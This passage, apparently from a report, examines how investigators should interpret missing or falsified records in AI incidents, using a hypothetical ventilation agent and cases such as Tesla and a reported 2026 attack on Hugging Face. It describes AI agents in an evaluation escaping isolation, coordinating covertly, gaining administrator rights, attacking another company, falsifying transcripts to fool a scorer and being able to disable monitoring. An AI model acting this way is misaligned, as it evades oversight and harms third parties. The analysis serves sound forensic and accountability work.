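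People also differ from a model in training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. An employee may keep an honest record because they understand why it matters, fear a fraud charge, or work beside colleagues who would notice a lie. The run therefore shows that this kind of distortion can happen, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how many employees would falsify a log.

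Penalties for gaps can directly affect what an AI agent records when it writes its own log. If the software firm penalized its ventilation agent in training for logging "approval not received", the agent might learn to leave that entry out. An investigator should find out whether the developer ever used the logs to score the agent in training. A log that the surrounding software writes automatically avoids this problem because the agent does not choose the words.

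### Protecting people who report problems

Aviation and medicine try to get honest reports by protecting the people who make them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 American reporting systems and proposes one for AI. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Reports are voluntary, and pilots who file them are protected from civil liability and from FAA penalties such as the suspension of a flying certificate. The public can see only anonymised reports. In medicine, drug manufacturers must report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration. Doctors and nurses can choose whether to report them, and are protected from civil liability if they do.

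The evidence that protecting reporters from penalties works is weaker than its wide use might suggest. Gailmard and colleagues credit incident reporting in aviation with helping to reduce deaths and near misses, but they are describing reports that airlines and manufacturers must file. They also warn that voluntary systems can miss many events even when they protect reporters. Neither point isolates the effect of immunity. A better test would count reports before and after a scheme introduced immunity and compare them with an independent source, such as radar data on aircraft that flew too close together, because a rise in reports alone could mean more honesty or more incidents.

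In the ventilation case, protected reporting would have been most useful before the injury. Suppose the employee noticed one morning that the agent had shut off the fans overnight without asking her, and nobody was hurt. If she could report this without risking discipline, the company might learn that its software had nowhere to enter an approval.

After an injury, such reports are less helpful. An anonymous report can't show what happened on a particular night, and a scheme that keeps reports out of court could deprive the resident of evidence. The protection should cover the report but leave the original logs open to disclosure, because otherwise a company could keep an awkward log out of court by attaching it to a report.

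Gailmard and colleagues also caution that broad or vague reporting duties can discourage people from filing reports or swamp the regulator with poor ones. They recommend that mandatory reporting start with a narrow set of severe events, with voluntary reports for the rest.

### Penalising records that nobody made

A penalty for failing to create a required record would deal with companies that would prefer to have no record, which protected reporting cannot reach. It would treat a company that logs nothing at least as severely as one that loses a log. It suits records that software can make automatically, because nobody has to remember to write them and falsifying one takes more effort than falsely ticking a box.

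For test reports, a penalty can also reverse the incentive not to test. In the worked example, suppose a regulator treated every product without a report as if it had scored 0. A firm that tested would score 0.5 on average, so it would test unless testing cost more than the 0.5 was worth to it. But the regulator would also treat a small firm with a safe product and no money for testing the same as the maker of the worst product.

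The regulator also has to say which tests it requires. Polinsky and Shavell note that a government with perfect control over how firms gather information could require disclosure without discouraging research, but that regulators know too little to have that control. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. A rule for AI agents might similarly require testing whether the agent asks for approval but overlook whether it waits for the answer.

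A penalty for blanks should be paired with a larger one for false entries. Suppose a blank costs the company $1,000 and an inspector checks one entry in fifty against telephone records or video. If each check reliably exposes a false entry, the fine for a false entry has to exceed $50,000 before an honest blank is cheaper. If the inspector checks one entry in five, the fine only has to exceed $5,000. These sums leave out conscience and reputation, which make many people honest at much lower fines, but they suggest that frequent checks are a better approach than enormous fines.

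### Credit for recording bad news

A regulator can also reward companies for keeping records. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that can show they followed the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. Meson describes this as a change from rules that only punish a missing record. But the defence rewards companies for proving they followed a framework, not for admitting that something went wrong.

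A reward for reporting bad results would have to be large enough to make reporting them worthwhile. In the worked example, suppose a regulator gave every firm that published its result a benefit worth 0.1 points of safety score, perhaps through lower fees. The score below which tested firms stay silent would fall from 0.41 to 0.32 if half of all firms had tested, and from 0.24 to 0.15 if nine in ten had. The worst results would remain hidden. Getting firms to publish those too would take a benefit of 0.5, because the only silent firms left would be untested ones, and buyers would assume an average score for them.

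Credit for disclosure is more likely to get companies to report mediocre results than dangerous ones, so regulators still need mandatory tests and inspections for the dangerous ones. It may work better inside a company, where a manager can promise not to discipline an employee for writing "shut-off went ahead without approval" in the log the night it happens. The promise should not cover false entries or entries the employee adds after learning that someone was injured.

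Regulators should give the credit as a discount on fines and fees. If a court reduced the injured resident's compensation instead, the resident would be paying for the company's reward for honesty.

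## How to tell an unrecorded step from an unknown one

Penalties and rewards may improve future records, but an investigator has to explain a gap that already exists. In the ventilation case, the events that could explain the missing approval record often leave different traces, so an investigator can rule some of them out. If the employee approved the shut-off in some of the remaining possibilities but not in others, the approval is unknown.

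The investigator should copy the most perishable evidence before analysing any of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run the model disappears first, followed by the context window and network traffic in transit. Logs and the agent's saved memory last longer. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data last longest. Injured people have trouble getting both the most perishable evidence, which survives only if someone was already capturing it, and the most durable, which usually stays with the developer. The property company should therefore suspend automatic deletion on the first morning and ask the software firm to do the same.

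### Whether the system could have recorded the step

The investigator needs to examine the software as it was on the night of the injury, since the firm may have updated it afterwards. The investigator should check whether it had a field for approvals, whether approvals appear in the log on other nights, and whether a test approval sent through a copy of the system reaches the log. If the software had nowhere to record an approval, the log would be empty whether or not the employee gave one, so the gap is not evidence either way.

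An agent's settings can't show what happened on a particular night. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every such email. The agent's settings include an approval step, but they don't record what the agent sent, so they can't establish whether the claim is true for any given month.

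A log can also record every action and still lack the fact in dispute. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion for yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company. A log can settle such a question only if it records both the legal category of the events and the relation between them that the answer depends on, such as who had authority at the time. A log with neither can justify suspicion but not a finding.

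One of Janssen's examples is whether a human was able to intervene, which depends on whether somebody had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. A plain log shows only that the agent acted, when, and whether it had permission. In the ventilation case, the entry might be "02:13, fans off, permitted" whether the employee was at her desk with ten minutes to object or asleep with ten seconds. To distinguish these cases, the log would have to record who could override the agent at that moment and how long the agent waited.

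The criterion is close to true by definition, since an investigator can't use a record alone to answer a question that depends on something the record leaves out. It is still a useful check before inferring anything from a gap. An investigator can combine sources, so a staff rota might supply what the log lacks. Janssen accepts that a log can meet the criterion and still be incomplete or false.

Janssen plans to test the criterion on three panels of experts. The first would get bare action logs, the second logs that also link related events, and the third logs with both links and legal categories. All the experts could answer "cannot determine". If the experts with bare logs did as well as those with the fullest logs, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. Janssen has reported no results, and recruitment was still pending in July 2026.

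### Marks that separate one absence from another

If the system could have recorded the approval, the investigator can look at what else is missing. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, distinguish values that nobody measured from measured values whose records are missing. In data from a Boston hospital, they found seven groups of laboratory tests that were nearly always present or missing together, probably because doctors order each group as a set. The same approach works for a building. An outage is a good explanation if temperature readings, door entries and approvals all stop at 01:50 and resume at 02:40, but a poor one if only the approval is missing.

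Some record systems are designed to make this easier. Health Level Seven (HL7), a standards organisation, publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, which lets software attach a reason to an empty field. HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason* lists 15 codes, and several match histories in the ventilation case:

- "Not performed" means that nobody carried out the procedure.
- "Unsupported" means that the system could not hold the value.
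- "Error" means that a fault in a system or process made the value unavailable.
- "Masked" means that the value is unavailable for security, privacy or similar reasons.
- "Asked but unknown" would fit an employee who no longer remembers.
- "Temporarily unknown" would fit a backup that engineers are still restoring.

No code specifically covers a record that someone made and later deleted, so the codes do not distinguish routine deletion from deliberate destruction. A code is also only a claim by whoever entered it, so a company could enter "error" to hide a refusal. According to HL7's *CodeSystem data-absent-reason*, using "masked" may itself breach confidentiality, presumably because an accurate code reveals that there is something to hide.

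A full entry for a step that staff did not take is more informative than a code. HL7's *QI-Core Implementation Guide* uses a format that names the activity, marks it as not done, and gives a date and a reason. In one example, a clinician did not give a patient ticagrelor because drug treatment was not indicated. A ventilation log could contain "02:13, not approved, employee did not answer". Such an entry lets the investigator tell an omission that somebody noticed from a forgotten entry. Without one, the investigator learns little, because a person who skips a step may also skip the note about it.

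Numbered entries help to identify lost records. If a log skips from 4118 to 4120, either something removed entry 4119 or the software assigned the number but failed to save the entry. An unbroken sequence makes it less likely that an approval was recorded and later lost. But a missing number does not show whether the lost entry was an approval or a refusal, and an approval given by telephone would never have had a number.

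If the logger sends a regular signal that it is running, such as an entry every minute, investigators can tell an outage from a night with nothing to record. In the earlier example of an automatic log, that difference moved the chance of approval from 9% to 90%. The signal should go to a different machine, because a fault that destroys the log could also destroy a signal stored with it. The signal can't show that the approval screen was connected to the logger, but an hourly test approval sent from the screen to the log would check that connection.

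#### Chained hashes

A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data changes. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so editing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that logs events such as approvals to deploy a model, with a checker that reports where the first mismatch is. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds entry numbers, so its checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

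The *aiAuthZ* design also handles routine deletion well. When the retention period ends, the system erases an entry's details but keeps the entry itself and the outcome of the decision, and it logs the erasure. An investigator who arrived in the eighth month could still see whether the agent had permission, and that the details had been deleted on schedule.

*BioFirewall* (2026) explains that a hash-chained log that has lost its last entries still passes as valid, because every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Someone who controls both the log and the checker can also rewrite the entries and recompute the hashes. An outside party can guard against both problems by keeping a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

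None of this shows that every event reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another chained log, lists completeness as a non-goal. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs an AI coding agent falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

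### Traces that somebody else recorded

To find out whether a log is complete, an investigator needs a record from a separate source. Dai and colleagues placed a second logger outside the agent's software to capture the agent's traffic with the model and its actions on the computer. They then used an automated comparison that checked each log against the other. In a test on 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations they had made to copies of the logs and flagged none of the 84 clean logs. Panels of three people who only read the logs did much worse, identifying 37% of a different set of 115 altered logs as altered.

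The second logger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those containing several commands. It saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 test runs, and each log looked complete. A ventilation agent with the same fault could have asked for approval in a reply that never reached its log.

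These tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that whoever runs the second logger is honest. The model's provider may keep its own copy of every call, which could help investigators check the second logger's records. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the second logger's exactly. In the ventilation case, investigators might be able to use such copies to find out whether the agent ever asked for approval.

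Ordinary business records can serve the same purpose, although each shows less than people tend to assume:

- A phone bill can show that the porter called the employee at 02:09 and that the call lasted three minutes. It can't show what they said.
- Network records can show that her laptop connected to the approval server, but usually not which button she pressed.
- Access records can show that someone used her badge or password. In Zhao's case, the mail server shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three. The fourth remains undecidable, because a person may have used the same account.
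- A maintenance ticket may name whoever agreed to the shut-off, but staff may have written it the next day, after they knew about the injury.

Separately written records that agree are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Zhao treats one email as properly approved because the agent's log, the mail server and the server that issues approvals all match on the recipient and the attachment.

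Two other emails in the same case show when a missing approval record proves that nobody gave approval. The first has a confirmation click in the agent's own chat window but no approval in the approval server's log. If that log is complete, nobody gave the approval that the firm's policy requires, and the firm's claim is false. The second email also has no approval on file, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao calls the second email undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

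*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that when several agents pass work along, a single missing handover record prevents an auditor from tracing anything after it back to the start. If the ventilation agent had passed its request to a scheduling agent and that message was lost, even complete records of the fans would not connect the shut-off to the employee.

### Estimating what both records missed

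Comparing two records can also show roughly how many events appear in neither. Suppose that over a year, a monitoring log shows 60 interventions (occasions when someone stopped or overrode an agent), maintenance tickets show 40, and 24 appear in both.

The log therefore contains 24 of the 40 interventions that have tickets, or 60%. If it is just as good at catching the interventions without tickets, its 60 entries are 60% of the total, and the total is 100:

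total = (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

The two sources together show 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 interventions, so 24 of the estimated 100 appear in neither. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 80 to 120.

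The estimate also gives the share of events that the log captures, which the earlier probability formula needs. If the log also captures 60% of approvals and, as assumed before, 10% of unapproved shut-offs have a false approval on file, a missing approval record lowers the probability that the employee approved the shut-off only from 90% to 80%.

The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, so that an intervention with a ticket is no more likely to be in the log than one without. Serious events often break this assumption because they attract attention from everyone. The following invented figures have the same totals, but the true number of interventions is 160:

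| | True number | In the log | In tickets | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious interventions | 40 | 30 | 28 | 21 |
| Minor interventions | 120 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| All interventions | 160 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

An analyst who used only the bottom row would still estimate 100 and miss 60 of the 84 hidden interventions. Separate estimates for serious and minor interventions give the right answers, 40 and 120. But the estimate for minor interventions is based on three matches, and one more would have reduced it to 90.

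In the extreme case, software opens every ticket automatically from a log entry. All 40 tickets then match the log, so the estimate is 60 and the log looks complete, however many interventions are missing from it. If staff instead open tickets mainly for interventions missing from the log, the estimate will be too high. If that reduced the overlap from 24 to 12, for example, the estimate would double to 200. Missed matches also raise the estimate, for example if an analyst doesn't recognise that a ticket from 08:00 describes a log entry from 02:00.

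Researchers use more elaborate versions of this method on real records, and the estimates can still span a wide range. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records captured between 53% and 72% of fatal incidents on that route, leaving between 608 and 1,390 unrecorded.

Records can also miss more events in one group than in another. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) re-examined cases of the nerve disease ALS among US military personnel from the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rates were 0.57 per 100,000 for people who had deployed and 0.38 for those who had not. Adjusting for missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, so the raw counts had understated the difference. An investigator who compares two buildings by their logged interventions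 could make a similar mistake if one building's logs are less complete.

The method would be risky for the best-known public lists of AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, and both depend on news reports. An incident on one list is therefore more likely to be on the other, so an estimate based on the two would probably be too low.

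Even a good estimate, like the earlier bounds on approvals, applies to the whole set and can't establish what happened on the night of the injury.

### Recording where and how one looked

An investigator might write "no approval found" after a month of searching or after one query with the wrong date. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model from legal research. It covers rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and treats the absence of a rule as a finding that needs its own evidence.

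They searched official gazettes, statute databases, and the publications of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms everywhere, translated into the language of the source. They counted a search as complete only after an outside expert had seen the results and no further document had been found. If a complete search found no rule in a given area, such as incident reporting, they recorded a "confirmed absence". If they couldn't finish the search, they marked the area "coverage uncertain".

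The team logged 205 confirmed absences, 78 of them for serious-incident reporting. It says a better-resourced search, or one by native speakers, might overturn some of them. It also left out defence, where the same question of unrecorded versus unknown arises, because nobody outside government can tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist.

Schwab and colleagues describe each of their 205 absences as a result for one jurisdiction and one area, but twenty jurisdictions and four areas give only 80 combinations. They probably counted absences separately for each legal document. An investigator should also state what is being counted, since "twelve missing approvals" could mean twelve shut-offs with no recorded approval or one shut-off whose approval is missing from twelve files.

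For the ventilation case, a documented search would list the systems and dates covered, the search terms, the person who ran it and any records that could not be searched. It would also give the time zone, because a shut-off at 00:30 in Berlin appears under the previous day in a log kept in universal time. The investigator should test the search on approvals known to exist. If it finds only 18 of 20, an empty result is much weaker evidence, as it was when the log could not capture telephone approvals.

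#### How access limits the conclusion

Even a thorough search covers only what the investigator can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model for AI forensics, the investigation of AI systems after an incident, around this limit. In their financial firm case, the provider has white-box access to the model itself, the firm has grey-box access to its own logs and prompts, and the regulator has a black-box view from outside.

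The provider, the firm and the regulator reach different conclusions about why the assistant promoted a fraudulent product. The provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious entry in the assistant's document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator can show a harmful pattern but can't tell whether the fault was in the model or in what people fed it. By then the provider has also updated the model, so the regulator's conclusion has low confidence.

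Investigators who follow the model establish their access at the start, request what they lack from the provider, and document anything they still can't reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this a first scaffold, and nobody has yet evaluated it across real investigations. The grades also work better for questions about why an AI model behaved as it did than for questions about human approval. The software firm could have every weight of the ventilation model and still not know about a telephone call, so investigators should state their access separately for each question.

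### The strongest conclusion each finding permits

The table applies these methods to the ventilation case. Each row assumes that the investigator has no other evidence about the approval.

| Finding | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The software had no place to record an approval | The approval is unknown, and the gap is not evidence. |
| The logger's regular signal stopped before the shut-off and resumed after it | The approval is unknown because the logger was down. |
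| An entry number is missing, or the hash chain is broken | Something removed, altered or failed to save an entry. It could have been an approval or a refusal. |
| The company deleted the whole month's log on schedule | The approval is unknown. Whether the company should have kept the log is a separate question. |
| An entry from that night reads "not approved" | The employee probably did not approve, unless the writer had a reason to lie. |
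| An outside record confirms that the approval log is complete, and it contains no approval | Nobody approved through that system. If the rules allowed no other route, the company broke them. |
| A phone bill shows a call between the porter and the employee before the shut-off | A call took place. Its content is unknown. |
| The phone bill shows the call, and both people separately describe the approval | The employee very probably approved, and nobody recorded it. |
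| The log contains 60% of the interventions that have tickets | The log misses about 40% of interventions if the sources are independent. This night remains unknown. |
| The search did not cover the software firm's servers | The investigator has not found an approval so far, and can't yet call it unrecorded. |

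## What missing records have meant in AI incidents

In the ventilation case, nobody learns whether the employee approved the shut-off. In a few real investigations, the missing record turned up later or an outsider read what a company had withheld, so we can check what each view of missing records would have got right.

### The Tesla data that was on the company's servers

In 2019 a Tesla Model S crashed in Key Largo, Florida, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The couple had been standing beside their parked SUV, according to Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025). The plaintiffs sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, saying the car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

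They expected Tesla to have data from the car's last moments. Tesla said it could not find the data, and Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording* quotes a CBS report that the company had claimed a video of the crash was deleted. The plaintiffs, however, had a chip from the car. According to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025), a hacker known as greentheonly, who had a following for recovering data from damaged Teslas, opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received a copy moments after the crash. Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcripts, puts the upload within about three minutes of the collision. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, according to The Spokesman-Review.

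Tesla had the record but did not produce it, which Electrek calls a cover-up. The copy on the server shows that Tesla could have produced the data, but not whether the people who answered the plaintiffs' request knew it was there. The deletion mark doesn't settle this either, since a car might routinely delete a file after uploading it.

The hacker used the data to make an annotated video that showed Autopilot plotting a path straight through the parked vehicle, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. He did not testify, but the plaintiffs' lawyers called an augmented video of the crash their most important evidence. The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data its cars would otherwise keep, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

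In early August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly liable, although the driver had admitted being distracted. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) puts the award against the company at $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict.

It is hard to tell how much the missing data contributed to that result. The plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They could have argued both points from the car's design alone. The data's disappearance may have mattered more to the punitive award, because punitive damages punish a defendant's conduct, but that award may also have reflected the plaintiffs' claim that the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

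#### If nobody had found the hacker

If the plaintiffs had never got past Tesla's answer that it could not find the data, a presumption like the German one would have covered steps that Tesla had a duty to record, such as a warning to the driver. The court would have presumed that the car gave no warning. The presumption would not by itself have established what path Autopilot had plotted, because that is a finding rather than a step. Florida's *Valcin* presumption would have helped the plaintiffs more because it presumes negligence itself, but a court would have had to extend it from surgeons to carmakers.

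The federal rule on lost electronic evidence would have helped the plaintiffs least. To get an adverse inference, they would have had to show that Tesla meant to deprive them of the data, and they would have had little evidence of that beyond Tesla's statement that it could not find the data. A judge might reasonably, but wrongly, have treated the missing data as neutral. Once the data was recovered, the rule no longer applied, because the data was not lost.

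Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if a defendant fails to disclose evidence at its disposal. Tesla's data would have counted as such evidence, but the plaintiffs would first have had to show that Tesla still had it. A rule against withholding records therefore also depends on someone finding out that the records exist.

To weigh the gap, an investigator would start with how reliably cars upload their data. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 crashes, the upload fails or the company later loses the data in 5%, so the company truthfully says it has none in 50 cases. In the other 950, it has the data but wrongly says it cannot find it 5% of the time, or in about 48 cases, through a poor search or dishonesty. A company that reports no data therefore has it almost half the time. With those odds, an investigator should look for another copy, which is how the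 plaintiffs got their evidence, before drawing any conclusion from the gap.

### What survived of the Hugging Face attack

The Tesla case depended on one set of data. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had more records than they could read, and some of those records were incomplete or false.

OpenAI had been using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at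 OpenAI's offices and could request data, but had no direct access to its systems.

| Evidence | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Message board | A copy made on 20 July, with more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents' transcripts, with their written reasoning | About 1,300, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Time of each action | Nothing in the transcripts. The investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked the method against 20 exact ones |
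| The main model involved | No access. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |
| The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Outside the agreed scope |

Some of the gaps in the transcripts were innocent, because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and wiped recent activity. To measure how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the week of the attack.

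The capture rate determines how strongly a missing entry in these transcripts suggests that an action didn't happen. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain agent wrote a certain message, but the agent's transcript doesn't show it. With a capture rate of 90% and no false entries, the probability falls to about 9%. The capture rate can't be used for agents that avoided the main board, because the investigators' largest set of transcripts came from a search for that board's name. The calculation also assumes that nobody deliberately removed the entry.

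#### Transcripts that the agents falsified

More than 7% of the transcripts contained an action the agent had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents believed that the evaluation's automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the answer improperly. Some falsified records to avoid this penalty, although OpenAI had apparently not built that check. This case is closer than Google's training run to that of an employee who fills in false approvals, because the agents reasoned openly about how to deceive the scorer.

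OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Perhaps the two findings concern different logs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the difference remains unexplained.

The investigators could not rule out more serious tampering, since a perfect deletion would leave no trace. They argued that it was unlikely, because agents able to delete all evidence of their actions would probably also have left some half-successful attempts, and the investigators found none.

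That argument also relies on something not being found, so its strength depends on how good the search was. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), too many for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The search for falsified actions found 96 cases but missed others that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The lack of half-successful attempts is therefore only moderate evidence, since an action can be fully recorded and still go unnoticed if no person reads the entry and no program interprets it correctly.

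The message board had a similar weakness. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it and could probably have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had made material changes, partly because they had little reason to.

If investigators here applied the clinical saying "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done" to every action, they would conclude that the agents had behaved well whenever their transcripts were blank, an odd result that would favour OpenAI. German law avoids this because its presumption covers only steps that the record-keeper should have taken. It could support a finding that nobody checked an agent, but not that the agent did no harm.

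### The alerts that people did see

OpenAI's records of human oversight did it more harm than missing records would have. According to OpenAI's report, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity in the company's research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the software hosting the board. They took that system offline, kept a copy of its storage and restricted what agents could do. But the leaders of incident response did not understand that the agents had been communicating with each other, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early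 signals could have led to an earlier response.

If OpenAI had lost every record of the June alert, a court that presumed an unrecorded check had not happened would have found that nobody looked at the suspicious activity. In fact, people looked at it and let the run continue. The truth is more useful than the presumption to someone suing OpenAI, because it shows that the company had a warning. A company in that position might gain from losing the record, even under a rule meant to punish the loss, unless a court found that it had destroyed the record on purpose.

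Anyone who took the lack of an alarm on 14 July as evidence that the agents had not attacked another company would also have been wrong. The attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, but OpenAI dates its detection of suspicious activity to 19 July.

OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the agent under observation could have turned the monitor off, an investigator can't treat the outage as neutral until they know who or what caused it. OpenAI's plan after the attack includes more monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

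### What California says is missing

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies mainly on missing safeguards rather than missing records. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and misled people about its precautions. It can support much of this with OpenAI's own account of the June and July alerts.

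The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over records. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of all the incidents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. No court has ruled on the dispute.

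The state has one advantage over the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, who had to recover the data themselves to show that it existed. OpenAI has already given three outsiders access to about 1,300 transcripts, and they have published their findings, so the company could hardly tell a court that it never had the transcripts. But those transcripts cover only one attack, and the state wants to know about all the others.

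In its complaint, California says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and the Associated Press quotes a passage in which the state calls the full extent of OpenAI's violations "unknown" and blames the company's lack of transparency. The state does not ask the court to presume further attacks. That is the right reading of the evidence, since a company might withhold a list of incidents because it contains something terrible, or because it describes unreleased models or the security flaws that the agents used. But not knowing the full extent is still a problem for a regulator. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as a violation, the state could not collect for those it did not know about. At $2,500 each, 80 incidents would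 cost each defendant only $200,000, so court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the fines.

The state and OpenAI also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report says one of its tools raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacting the company. The time of the alert and the emails between the companies should settle this, if both companies have kept their records.

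Other states have tried to preserve such records. Fifteen Republican attorneys general sent OpenAI a formal demand to preserve evidence from the incident, according to Park in the news site Forkast. Such a demand makes a later deletion much harder to explain as routine. It can't recover anything OpenAI had already erased, and the company had an innocent reason to erase data in July. To remove the agents from its systems, OpenAI reimaged the compromised machines, which normally overwrites their disks, and began rebuilding the affected cluster. Any logs stored only on those disks would be lost unless someone had copied them first. An investigator who finds such a gap should ask for the copy and the date of the clean-up before suspecting a cover-up.

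### Evidence that only the reviewer saw

When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw evidence that Anthropic had openly withheld from the public. Anthropic redacted five passages from the published version but showed them to METR. It also gave METR a confidential supplement for an updated review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the supplement's contents, which included an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the questions from a survey of staff about their use of its models, with details of how the company had followed up with participants.

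A redaction on its own is weak evidence of a bad result, because an AI developer may have commercial or security reasons to keep even favourable results from its competitors. The economic argument that silence suggests a bad result assumes that a developer loses nothing by publishing.

A reader can learn more from the reviewer's reasons. Part of METR's criticism in May was that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked one way AI might greatly speed up research. A reader who assumed the weak point was in the redacted material could easily have missed these problems with the evidence and reasoning.

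Under the strict rule against withholding, a court would presume the worst about the five redacted passages, but only after ordering Anthropic to disclose them, which the public cannot do. Someone who thinks a gap proves nothing would ignore the redactions and judge only the published argument. METR's access allowed a better answer than either approach, but readers have to trust METR.

How far readers can trust a reviewer depends partly on what the company may remove from the review. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of their report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement makes redactions much less harmful, because it comes from people who have seen the redacted material. The investigators also admitted that worry about discouraging other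 companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stood by their conclusions. Reviewers would not have that worry if companies could not refuse them.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

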